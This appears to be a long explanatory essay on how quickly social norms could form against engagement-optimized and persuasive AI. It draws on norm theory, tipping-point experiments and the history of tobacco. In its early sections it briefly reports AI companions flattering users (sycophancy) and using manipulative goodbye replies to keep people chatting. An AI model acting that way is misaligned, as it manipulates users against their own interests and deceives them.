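# How quickly social norms can form against harms from engagement-optimized AI

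## What it means for a norm against a harm to form

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect it of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of smoking in public without asking permission, a well-established practice that became unacceptable rather suddenly. Something similar may happen to certain uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Some companies design conversational AI to keep people talking for as long as possible, and campaigners or fraudsters can use the same technology to change people's minds. Some of these uses do harm, and how soon public disapproval could restrain them is largely an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what counts as a norm and when one starts counting.

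### Norm, attitude, habit and law

A father who smokes on the balcony when his small daughter is in the room is following a social norm only if he does it because he believes other parents do the same and would think badly of him if he smoked inside. If he goes out because he thinks smoke is bad for her, he is acting on a private attitude. If he goes out because he likes the air there and smoked on the balcony before she was born, it is a habit. If he doesn't smoke in the car with her because he could be fined, he is responding to the law.

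A father who goes outside to smoke may be following a norm, his own conviction, or habit, and his behavior looks the same in each case. The difference shows when his beliefs about other people change. Suppose he learns that most parents he knows smoke beside their children and see nothing wrong with it. He may start smoking indoors if he was following a norm, but he will still go outside if he was acting from conviction or habit.

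The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, argues that this conditionality distinguishes social norms from other behaviour. Her later book, *Norms in the Wild*, sets out three conditions. A person must expect enough others to behave in a given way, must believe those others think one ought to, and must prefer to conform because of these expectations. Opening an umbrella in the rain is not a social norm, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did. The others who matter are a particular group, which Bicchieri calls the reference network, so a norm can be strong in one group and absent in another. For the father, the network might be the parents at his daughter's nursery.

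Attitudes can differ from norms, which matters for any estimate of how quickly a norm can form. People's beliefs about what others approve of predict their behaviour better than their own opinions, which predict it poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately reject a practice but wrongly believe that others accept it. Where it exists, much of the change in attitudes has already happened privately, so a norm can form quickly once people learn what others think.

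A legislature adopts a law on a known date and writes down whom it binds, whereas a norm grows out of many interactions, usually with no clear starting date, and people enforce it with gossip, ridicule and exclusion. A law can help a norm form, as when a ban on smoking in restaurants leads diners to see smoking there as antisocial, but it has not produced a norm if people obey it only when an inspector is near. A strong norm also makes the next law easier to pass.

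Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from moral norms, which people feel bound to follow regardless of what others do, though she grants that the line is debatable. A norm against a harm such as smoking beside a child could well start as a social norm and become a moral one, which would make it harder to reverse.

### What people do and what people approve of

Robert Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, split the idea of a norm in two. A descriptive norm is what people believe most others do. An injunctive norm is what people believe most others approve or disapprove of. (Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for cases where the behaviour of others is itself the reason to conform. Surveys generally follow the wider usage.)

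Their best-known experiments show why one needs both terms. In a hospital parking garage, 139 visitors returned to their cars and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. The researchers had either cleaned the garage or strewn it with rubbish. When the garage was dirty, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when it was clean. When an accomplice had just drawn attention to the floor by dropping a handbill, the figures were 54% and 6%. Disapproval of littering was widespread and presumably the same in both conditions, but the evidence of what other people did differed. These results suggest that disapproval restrains people only weakly while everyone can see that the practice is common, though they cannot show how long a norm takes to form.

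Denormalization is the process by which an accepted practice becomes socially disapproved. The term comes from tobacco control, where it also refers to a deliberate strategy. Voigt (2013), in *If you smoke, you stink*, describes this strategy as working on both kinds of norm by making smoking less visible and less acceptable. California's health department wanted surroundings in which tobacco would be "less desirable, less acceptable, and less accessible".

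### The AI products at issue

Engagement optimization means designing or training a product to increase how long or how often people use it. Sometimes developers state this goal openly, as with the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce. In other cases their intent is harder to establish. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, treats warmth and human-like cues as deliberate choices. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, may instead emerge from training and then go uncorrected. The study treats both as foreseeable, but members of the public looking for someone to blame may not.

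An AI companion is a conversational AI that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not a company sold it as one. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines the term by the companionship a system provides, regardless of its designer's intention. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude therefore count as companions when people use them for company. This blurs the boundary of any future norm, because people can use the same program for both companionship and tasks such as editing a spreadsheet.

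Persuasive AI is an AI system that someone uses to change people's beliefs or choices through conversation or tailored messages. The definition includes both beliefs and choices because an effect on one is a poor guide to the effect on the other. In the experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the AI conversations that moved attitudes most were not the ones that moved behaviour most. Not all persuasion is objectionable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument, from manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make judgments. A norm against all persuasive AI would also condemn a chatbot that uses accurate facts to persuade someone to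 get vaccinated, so a workable norm probably has to single out manipulation, which people have trouble noticing.

A product tuned for use time can work against its users because the company sees their minutes and messages but not whether they are glad of them afterwards. Minutes would be a fair substitute if people always did what they wanted on reflection, but they don't. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that sincerely wants to serve its users but observes only their engagement, while the users make choices in the moment that conflict with what they actually want. In the model, users can have long sessions from which they gain very little, and a series of changes can steadily raise engagement until people abruptly quit. Other changes raise engagement and also make users happier, so the company can't tell from engagement alone whether a change helped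 or harmed them. Knox and colleagues compare the problem to handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. A chatbot can also keep users in ways that a news feed can't. According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), manipulative replies to a user's goodbye keep people in the chat longer than they intended, through pressure rather than enjoyment.

### Whom the disapproval falls on

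"A norm against harmful AI" could mean disapproval of the user, of a company's design choice, or of the person who deploys AI to persuade others. These norms apply to different people, and there is no reason to expect them to form at the same pace.

The first two can diverge widely, as they did with tobacco. The advertisement that gave Voigt's chapter its title shows a man walking away from a woman in a bar because she smells of smoke. It targets the smoker and contains no health information. Voigt reports a study in which 38% of smokers agreed that most people think less of a person who smokes, and points to evidence that stigma leads smokers to hide the habit and avoid asking for help. The American "Truth" campaign targeted the manufacturers instead, at one point placing body bags around a tobacco company's headquarters. Voigt prefers this approach because it moves the blame to the industry,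 though the research she cites links it only to intentions to quit and found no effect on quitting itself.

With AI companions, disapproval of the user would mean mocking a lonely person for loving a chatbot. That norm might form fast, since ridicule takes little effort, and it could easily make matters worse by driving people to hide their use. Disapproval of the design choice would target a firm whose app sends messages pleading with people not to leave. Executives and engineers would have to follow that norm, and their reference network includes competitors, investors and recruits as much as the general public. With persuasive AI, the disapproval would target whoever uses the system to influence others, such as a campaign that uses chatbots to persuade voters. In this case the people harmed did not choose the product, as with secondhand smoke.

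It follows that a survey in which most people call AI romance embarrassing is no evidence of a norm against engagement optimization.

### Four dates

Claims about how quickly a norm formed often omit the starting point. Using the same four dates for every case gives "faster" a definite meaning. A hypothetical case is a household lamp oil whose fumes damage children's lungs.

| Date | What counts | Lamp oil (invented) | Years from here to the last date |
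|---|---|---|---|
| Mass use | A large part of the population uses the product or lives with its effects | 1930 | 50 |
| Credible evidence of harm | Independent specialists have published findings that their peers take seriously, whether or not the public has heard | 1955 | 25 |
| Trigger | An event, such as a death, report or verdict, after which disapproval rises sharply | 1975 | 5 |
| Majority disapproval with changed behaviour | Most people disapprove, and the practice itself has clearly declined | 1980 | 0 |

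Society took fifty, twenty-five or five years to turn against the oil, depending on when the count starts. The fifty years include the time scientists needed to discover the harm. Twenty-five years is the relevant figure for someone who already has the evidence and wonders how long the public will take to act on it. The five-year figure measures how fast opinion moves once it has started to change.

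The shortest interval, measured from the trigger, can make a norm seem to have formed faster than it did. People identify a trigger by looking back from the change that followed. If children had also died of the fumes in 1961 and 1968 without much public reaction, nobody would call those deaths triggers, and a campaigner in 1961 could not have known that a later death would be counted as the trigger. Measuring from the trigger therefore leaves out the wait before it, which may be most of the time the norm took to form. The choice of cases is biased in a similar way, because histories of norm change rarely include practices that never met with general disapproval.

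The last date requires both disapproval and a change in behaviour, because people may express disapproval to interviewers without acting on it, and a tax, a shortage or a better product may change behaviour without any disapproval. A case that is still under way has no last date, so its duration can only be given as a minimum, the number of years so far.

### How researchers measure a norm

The most direct method of measuring a norm is to ask people about other people. In teaching material, Bicchieri (2016) recommends measuring the behaviour first and then people's beliefs about that behaviour, and her definition also calls for questions about what others think one should do. Such questions can differ only slightly in wording from questions about a person's own attitude. *Adolescents’ perceptions of tobacco accessibility and smoking norms and attitudes*, a study of Scottish adolescents, measures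 an injunctive norm by asking "Do your friends think it is OK" for people your age to smoke, and an attitude by asking "Do you think it is OK".

The answers to such questions may not agree. In *Perceived non-smoking norms and motivation to stop smoking, quit attempts, and cessation*, Jackson, Proudfoot and colleagues (2020) analysed a 2016 survey of 1,521 adults in England. Fewer than one in five smoked, but about two thirds called smoking common or very common, and 16% called it uncommon. Between 60% and 77% thought that others disapproved of smoking, depending on whether the question was about partners, family, friends or people in general. Among smokers, the range was 17–48%. By these measures, England had an injunctive norm against smoking in 2016 but not a descriptive one.

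Support for restrictions is a second measure, useful mainly because the records go back further and there is often nothing better for older cases. Researchers at UC San Diego used answers from 1.5 million Americans between 1992 and 2022 on whether to allow smoking in hospitals, bars, playgrounds and other places. Support for smoke-free places rose steadily, and states with more support had fewer smokers. Strictly speaking, such questions measure individual attitudes rather than norms, and states with few smokers would favour bans anyway.

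A norm can also weaken, or seem to. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* followed daily smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The share who agreed that society disapproves of smoking rose from 83% to 87% by 2006–2007, then fell to 78%. The share whose friends mostly smoked hardly changed. One possible reason for the fall is that the smokers who felt the disapproval most had quit and were no longer in the group, but we can't tell from these figures alone.

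Survey answers also lean towards what respondents think they ought to say. *Measuring Norms* (Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough, 2024) examined this risk for one of the standard methods of eliciting norms. Survey answers can be checked against observed behaviour, such as sales. This is harder for AI companions, because people use them in private and the companies hold the usage records.

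## Models and laboratory experiments on how fast norms change

A survey can measure how far a norm has spread by a given date, but estimating how fast it will spread requires a model of how one person's disapproval affects another's. Sociologists and economists have proposed such models since the 1970s, and more recently they have tested some of them in the laboratory.

### How one objection leads to another

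*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the share of a group that must act before that person will too. At this point, which differs from person to person, the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the costs. Granovetter's main example is a riot, where each additional rioter makes arrest less likely for the others. He also applied the idea to strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures, and it applies equally well to objecting to a smoker at the dinner table.

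Granovetter describes a crowd of 100 people in a square. One of them will riot alone, another will riot once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to someone who will join only after 99 others. The first person breaks a window, the next joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs two predecessors replaces the person who needed one, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe one as a mob and the other as law-abiding people watching a troublemaker. Granovetter concludes that one can't safely infer what people want from what their group does. Silence about a harmful practice is therefore weak evidence that people accept it.

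The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. If *p* is the share of people acting now, the share acting in the next round is the share whose threshold is *p* or lower. The process stops when a round adds nobody. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell-shaped distribution, keeping the average at 25 people and varying only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation grew, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2.

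If real norms were this fragile, they would be impossible to forecast. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, about half would produce one rioter or none because, by chance, they lacked an instigator or a first follower. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to such accidents. In the crowd where the riot failed, for example, someone who needed two others to riot first might have joined after one on impulse, which would have kept the riot going.

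### Deriving a tipping point

Thresholds depend on what people stand to gain or lose. Suppose a dinner guest dislikes seeing someone smoke beside a baby. If she objects and others join her, she gains *b*. If she objects and nobody does, she loses *c*. Saying nothing gains and loses nothing. She takes the share of people who already disapprove openly, *p*, as the chance that others will back her up. Her expected gain from speaking is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive once

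*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If she loses 3 by objecting alone and gains 1 by objecting with others, she speaks up only when more than 75% of people disapprove openly. If she loses 1 and gains 3 instead, she speaks up when more than 25% do, even though her opinion of the smoke is the same. When most people face similar gains and losses, this percentage is also the tipping point, above which most of the people who don't yet hold the new norm adopt it. A campaign could therefore lower the tipping point without persuading anyone that smoke is harmful, for instance by making it less awkward to object.

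### Whether a norm tips and when

Knowing a group's tipping point lets us predict whether disapproval will spread through it, but not how quickly. Granovetter's model runs in rounds of no fixed length, so the cascade through 100 people could take minutes in a crowded square or decades among people who seldom meet.

Logistic growth is the simplest way to add a calendar. It assumes that people change their minds when they meet someone who already disapproves, so the share who disapprove grows each year at the rate

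d*p*/d*t* = *r* *p*(1 − *p*).

Disapproval spreads slowly at first because there are few disapprovers to meet, fastest when 50% disapprove, and then slowly again because few people are left to convince. Under this equation, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) rises by *r* every year. The ratio itself is 1/9 when 10% disapprove and 1 when 50% do, so getting from 10% to 50% takes ln(9)/*r*, or about 2.2/*r* years.

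| Growth rate *r* per year | From 1% to 10% | From 10% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.0 years | 11.0 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.5 | 4.8 years | 4.4 years | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2.4 years | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |

Disapproval takes slightly longer to rise from 1% to 10% than from 10% to 50%, though hardly anyone would notice the earlier rise. Someone who starts timing the change once disapproval is visible will miss about half the time it took to reach a majority.

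The rate *r* depends on how often people encounter the practice, how often they see others react to it, and how readily they change their minds. As an invented example, suppose a person sees someone smoke near a child 40 times a year, each time with one other adult present. An adult who disapproves shows it one time in ten, and one such reaction in twenty changes the person's mind. Then *r* is 40 × 1/10 × 1/20, or 0.2. If disapproving adults showed it half the time, *r* would be 1, and the 11 years would shrink to 2.2 even though people were no easier to persuade. People often use AI companions alone, which would keep *r* low even if many disapproved.

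Unlike a threshold model, a logistic model predicts how long a norm will take to spread, but it also predicts that disapproval will always prevail eventually, however few people start it. Researchers can estimate a new norm's growth rate, *r*, only from growth that has already happened, and the rate may not stay constant.

### Committed minorities

The best-known figure in this field, 25%, comes from an experiment in which people named faces. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired group members at random and asked both partners to name the same face. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they did not. Players saw only their partner's choice and did not know their group's size. Every group quickly settled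 on one name.

The researchers then added confederates who kept pushing a different name. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and by the final round an average of only 6% of the other players had adopted the new name. In the other five groups they made up between 25% and 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, the confederates failed in one and succeeded in the other, where there was just one more of them.

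A quarter of the group could be enough because players saw only one partner at a time. A player who could see everyone's choices would do best to keep the old name until half the group had switched. In Centola and colleagues' model, each player goes by roughly the last dozen encounters. Someone who happens to meet several confederates in those encounters will switch, which makes the new name more common for the next player. The minority must be larger when players remember more encounters, but still well under half.

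The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, because the researchers set the size of the minority and observed what followed. It is much weaker evidence about norms against harms. The players had no reason to care which name won, and presumably nobody thought the others ought to use it, so the norm that changed was closer to a descriptive one than an injunctive one.

### Why people keep a norm that hurts them

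Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a situation closer to that of a harmful practice. They put 1,020 students into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In every round, each student met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm. Then, a few at a time, students began to earn more from green, until all of them would have been better off if the whole society had switched. The economists compare this to people gradually learning that smoking is bad for them.

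A player whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the society was choosing that colour, so the first people to try green paid the most. The tipping point in this game is ½ × (1 − benefit/penalty), where the benefit is the extra income from one's preferred colour and the penalty is the maximum for a mismatch. It is always below 50% when switching is worthwhile, because people who stay with blue also start paying penalties as others switch. The dinner guest who stays silent differs from these players because he or she loses nothing, however many people object.

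Simulations predicted that societies with a tipping point below about 35% would almost always change. As the tipping point rose above that level, the predicted chance of change quickly fell to zero because too few people would accept the loss from going first. Andreoni and colleagues then ran nine versions of the game with six societies in each.

| Version of the game | Tipping point | Societies that changed, out of 6 |
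|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from switching | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 |
| Public information on what most people prefer | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 |
| Instant information on what others choose | 43% | 1 |

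The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows. In the baseline, no more than 20% of a society ever chose green at one time, even when nearly everyone would have preferred it. Students who could set the penalty themselves raised it, which made matters worse. In a later summary, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, Andreoni and colleagues explain that those who still preferred blue wanted to deter deviation, while many who preferred green wanted to avoid the losses of a messy transition. (The summary counts ten successes rather than nine across the poll and the public information.) Most students who led a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout.

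Five of six societies changed when the poll showed people what others wanted. The instant information instead showed what others did, which for a long time was to choose blue. One society changed rapidly with this information, but in the others students made fewer attempts than in the baseline, apparently because they saw at once that they were alone. So making a practice more visible may delay a norm against it if people see the practice but not the disapproval. With six societies per version, the difference between three and five successes could be chance, but the difference between none and five probably isn't.

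### Correcting what people believe about each other

Andreoni and colleagues told all their students how preferences would change, which largely ruled out pluralistic ignorance. Outside the laboratory, people have to guess what others prefer, and they may guess badly for years. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied what young married men in Saudi Arabia thought about women working outside the home. Husbands there commonly make the final decision on whether their wives take a job.

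Economists brought 500 men in Riyadh together in sessions of 30. Each session drew from one area, so the average participant knew about half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three quarters underestimated how many in their session had agreed, even though they earned money for accurate guesses. The economists then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true number. At the end, each man could either take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the men who had heard the true number chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. The increase came from men who had underestimated the support.

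Three to five months later, the economists telephoned the men. Those who had learned the true number were more likely to report that their wives had applied for jobs (16% against 6%) and been interviewed (6% against 1%). They also still gave higher estimates of how many of their neighbours supported women working. The sample was too small to show whether more wives had found jobs. In a separate trial with a survey company, about 300 women chose between conducting interviews by telephone from home and conducting them in malls for 20% more pay. Learning how many men supported women's work raised the share choosing the malls from 18% to 33%.

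This is the strongest evidence that a norm can change within months, but it also shows how long one can persist. A regional survey in 2010–2011 had already found 79% support among Saudi men of the same age. If they were misjudging one another then too, the private majority went unnoticed for about seven years. Bursztyn and colleagues found the largest errors among men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives. To check whether men were merely giving a respectable answer, they also used a method that hid each individual's opinion, and support was still 80%. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns in answers about the effect on families. People may therefore misjudge each other on one question but not on a closely related one.

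The quick result depended on an existing majority. Telling people the truth about each other's opinions cannot create disapproval where most people privately see nothing wrong, and it could even reassure those who continue the practice. The Saudi men also learned that they could safely do something. The experiment did not test whether people learn as easily that others will think less of them for doing something, which a norm against a harm requires.

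### Recent models of convergence time

Until recently, most modellers asked how large a committed minority had to be to change a convention. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) examines how long the minority takes to convert everybody. In its simulations, ordinary agents adopt whichever of two behaviours they have seen more often among their neighbours, now and in the recent past. Members of the committed minority never change their behaviour, but they can move around the network.

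The researchers used more than 350,000 runs to fit an equation for the time to full adoption. Doubling the committed minority cut this time to roughly a third. Longer memories slowed the change, though each further increase in memory had less effect. Even a little movement sped up adoption greatly, because it brought the committed agents into contact with new neighbours. More connections usually helped too, except when the minority was small and memories were long, so that the old behaviour drowned out the new one. Campaigners might conclude that visiting many communities works better than staying in one.

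Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues (2026), in *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, found conditions in which that advice could fail. In their model, agents sometimes copy their neighbours and sometimes weigh the payoffs. When a new norm requires little sacrifice and people conform only weakly, a single contact can pass it on, and it spreads rapidly. When it requires a large sacrifice and people conform strongly, each person needs encouragement from several others. The norm then spreads slowly at first, and it spreads better if early adopters are clustered than if they are scattered. A norm that requires people to give up a habit or a source of income seems closer to the high-sacrifice case, so ten objectors in one school might achieve more than one in each of ten schools.

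None of these models produces a forecast in years. A simulated step might stand for an hour or a month, and Shymanski and colleagues describe their work as a study of mechanisms rather than a prediction about any particular society. The models can be used to rank conditions by how much they affect the speed of norm change, and historical comparisons can test that ranking.

### What the laboratory leaves out

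A player in a naming game can drop the old name as soon as it stops earning rewards, but a smoker who comes to agree that smoking near children is wrong may still find it hard to stop. With an addictive product, a majority can therefore disapprove well before behaviour changes, and the norm as dated here would form later than a model of opinions suggests.

In the experiment, no company profited from the old name for a face either. An industry that profits from a practice can make objectors look foolish, which raises the cost *c* of speaking up, or cast doubt on the evidence, which lowers *r*. It could also pay for a committed minority of its own. Centola and colleagues mention research suggesting that the Chinese government paid people to steer online discussion anonymously, so a committed minority can be used to defend a practice as well as to overturn one.

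The experiments also made behaviour unusually easy to see, because each player learned the partner's choice in every round and no one could hide or misreport a choice. The sessions run by Andreoni and colleagues lasted less than 75 minutes, too short to show what happens over years, as campaigners tire, opponents regroup and newcomers arrive who never heard the original argument.

### Why 25% is not a general rule

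Despite these differences, the 25% figure is also used outside the naming game. *A Minimal Dynamical Model for Incubation-Outbreak Transitions in Social Norm Diffusion* (2026) gives it as the typical size of a minority that can overturn a consensus, although the paper also lists fatigue and backlash against successful reforms as reasons change stalls. Centola and colleagues had warned that they did not expect 25% to be universal. None of their ten groups had a minority between 21% and 25%, and earlier theories and case studies had put the critical share anywhere from 10% to 40%.

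The simulations by Shymanski and colleagues support this warning. When the committed agents stayed in place, they had to make up between 28% and 40% of the population to convert a majority within the time allowed. When they moved in a quarter of the steps, between 8% and 19% was enough. The required share also fell when the simulation ran for longer, and given enough time even a small minority usually won. The "tipping point" in such a model therefore depends partly on how long the researcher runs it. Real minorities have limited time and, unlike the simulated ones, can become discouraged. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that some norms stay fixed for decades and that unwritten norms more often persist than change rapidly.

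Even a correctly measured tipping point may not be enough to predict whether a norm will change. Andreoni and colleagues kept the tipping point at 43% in six of the nine versions of their experiment, but the number of societies that changed in those six still ranged from none to five, depending largely on what people expected of each other.

The 25% in the naming game used the new name at every opportunity and never gave in. A survey respondent may disapprove of a practice and never mention it to anyone, so a poll in which 25% of people disapprove is not a sign that the norm is about to tip.

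## The historical record on tobacco

The laboratory experiments left out addiction and companies with money to lose. The history of smoking in the United States includes both, and pollsters have tracked it since the 1940s. Most Americans came to disapprove of smoking around other people, but not until about 35 years after researchers published good evidence that cigarettes kill.

### From the first evidence to the 1964 report

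Cigarettes were in mass use by the middle of the twentieth century. In 1944, 41% of Americans told Gallup that they smoked (Blizzard, *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*). The Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) describes people smoking in hospitals, on aeroplanes and at medical conferences. American consumption peaked in the early 1960s at about 4,400 cigarettes a year per adult, or about twelve a day, with nonsmokers included in the average.

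Reformers had tried to stop cigarette smoking much earlier. In the first two decades of the twentieth century, 15 states banned the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes. The campaigners objected mainly on moral and social grounds, and the bans didn't last. Tate (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Movement From 1950*, points out that these early activists had the advantage of attacking a product that was only starting to become popular. Later activists faced a product that most people accepted, but they had medical evidence against it.

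That evidence became solid in 1950, when researchers published several case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that only 2 of 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men without it. People could hardly have noticed the link for themselves, because about 96% of the men without lung cancer smoked too. Other researchers then followed large groups over time. In 1954 the American Cancer Society announced results from 180,000 older men, among whom heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of non-smokers.

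Americans quickly heard that smoking might cause lung cancer. By 1954, 83% had heard or read this, but only 41% believed it. Cigarette consumption dipped in 1953 and 1954, then rose every year until 1963.

In 1962 Surgeon General Luther Terry set up a committee to settle whether smoking was harmful. He excluded anyone who had taken a public position on the question, and he let medical associations, government agencies and the tobacco industry strike names from the list of candidates. The ten members reviewed existing research and concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Terry's predecessor had said the same in a medical journal in 1959, but his statement drew little public attention. Terry announced the committee's conclusion to about 200 reporters on a Saturday, partly to get into the Sunday newspapers, and it received enormous publicity.

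Disapproval of smoking didn't rise sharply after the 1964 report, so the report fits the definition of a trigger poorly, even though it is the natural choice. In a 1966 Harris poll, 40% of Americans called smoking a major cause of lung cancer, and a third were unsure. The smoking rate in Gallup's polls stayed between 40% and 45% until 1972, by which time 70% believed that smoking caused lung cancer. Over almost two decades, belief in the harm rose by nearly 30 percentage points while the share of smokers barely changed.

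### Why knowledge worked so slowly

Doctors responded much sooner than the public. About 60% of them smoked in 1949, 30% in 1964, and 5–10% by the early 1980s, according to surveys. They smoked the same addictive cigarettes as everyone else, so addiction can't fully explain why the public took so long. But doctors could read the research, saw the patients, and worked with colleagues who were quitting. In a 1954 survey in Massachusetts, most doctors already believed that heavy smoking might lead to lung cancer, including 55% of those who smoked.

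Addiction still mattered, partly because almost nobody called smoking an addiction. The 1964 committee classed it as a habit, and no Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive until 1988. Until then, people could assume that anyone who kept smoking had weighed the risk and accepted it. Smokers who found it hard to stop also had a reason to doubt the evidence. A 1956 study found that among non-smokers, the better educated were more likely to accept the link between smoking and disease, while among smokers, the better educated were more likely to question it.

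The harm was also slow to appear. Deaths from smoking rose several decades after smoking did, so a bystander who disapproved could not point to any immediate harm.

The tobacco companies used this uncertainty. In December 1953, their executives met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and agreed on a common strategy. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it. They set up a research committee, hired a respected scientist to run it, and paid for studies that drew attention away from cigarettes. Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) quotes the line "Doubt is our product" from a 1969 industry memo.

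Tobacco companies only had to persuade people that experts still disagreed about the harm from cigarettes, which was easier than persuading them that cigarettes were safe. In a 1966 government survey, more than 60% of smokers agreed that the link with cancer was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics", an objection the industry had promoted. Well over half also thought that most people would remain unconvinced until the industry itself admitted the harm. People who expect others to be unconvinced have less reason to speak up.

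Advertising money helped to limit coverage of the health risks of smoking. After Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971, the five largest tobacco companies raised their spending on magazine advertising from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976. A sample of major magazines cut their coverage of smoking and health by 65% in the years after the ban. The Surgeon General's 2014 review also cites a study in which magazines with an average amount of cigarette advertising were 38% less likely to cover the risks than magazines with none.

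The other defence was personal choice. *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) shows that the companies used "freedom of choice" in two senses. In their publicity it meant liberty, and in court it meant that smokers alone were to blame for their injuries. Blaming smokers was hard to reconcile with the companies' campaign to cast doubt on the risks. The historian Robert Proctor complained in 2007 that companies facing lawsuits now claimed everyone had always known the risks. Many smokers accepted the blame anyway. One man in the focus groups reported in *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation* said, "I can't blame the tobacco companies; it is still me." Personal choice was a good answer to objections as long as the smoker seemed to be the only person harmed.

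### The turn to harm to others

Many non-smokers disliked smoke before anyone had shown it could hurt them. In a 1970 survey, more than three quarters of people who had never smoked found it annoying to be near a smoker, and 58% of the men and 72% of the women among them wanted smoking allowed in fewer places. This looks like the private discontent that Bursztyn and colleagues found in Riyadh, although nobody seems to have asked these non-smokers what they thought others wanted.

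Campaigners began to voice that annoyance publicly. In 1971 Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld called for a ban on smoking in restaurants, theatres, aeroplanes, trains and buses, and proposed a "Bill of Rights" for non-smokers. Local groups formed around the same time, including Californians for Nonsmokers' Rights and the Group Against Smoking Pollution (GASP), which had chapters in several states. They borrowed language from the civil rights and environmental movements and argued that the right to breathe clean air outweighed the right to enjoy a harmful habit. In June 1975 the Third World Conference on Smoking and Health included a panel on non-smokers' rights, according to Bunk's *Nonsmokers, Unite!*.

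A court soon applied the idea to the workplace. In *Shimp v. New Jersey Bell* (1976), Donna Shimp, an office worker allergic to cigarette smoke, asked a judge to make her employer protect her from it. The judge ordered the company to ban smoking in her work area, noting that it already banned smoking near its telephone equipment. The argument from choice was especially weak there because a worker can't easily avoid a smoky office.

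Bayer and Colgrove (2002) write in *Science, politics, and ideology in the campaign against environmental tobacco smoke* that activists in the 1970s demanded far-reaching smoking bans while the evidence was still "suggestive and incomplete". The 1972 Surgeon General's report described other people's smoke as a source of discomfort whose health risks were unknown.

Stronger evidence came in 1981, when Takeshi Hirayama published a study of 91,540 non-smoking wives in Japan he had followed for 14 years. Those married to smokers had more lung cancer, and wives of heavy smokers had the highest risk. The tobacco industry arranged critical letters to the journal, commissioned research meant to find bias in the study, and bought newspaper advertisements against it. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health and the Social Acceptability of Smoking* quotes an internal document from the tobacco company R.J.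 Reynolds that explains why the industry was alarmed. Its writer feared that smoking could not remain acceptable if people saw smokers as "disease spreaders".

The industry's own polls showed the same trend. An industry text reproduced in *Clean Air Laws Reduce Sales* reports that in 1974 fewer than half of Americans thought it was probably hazardous to be around people who were smoking. About a decade later, nearly seven in ten thought so. The share of smokers who held this view rose from 30% to a majority over the same period.

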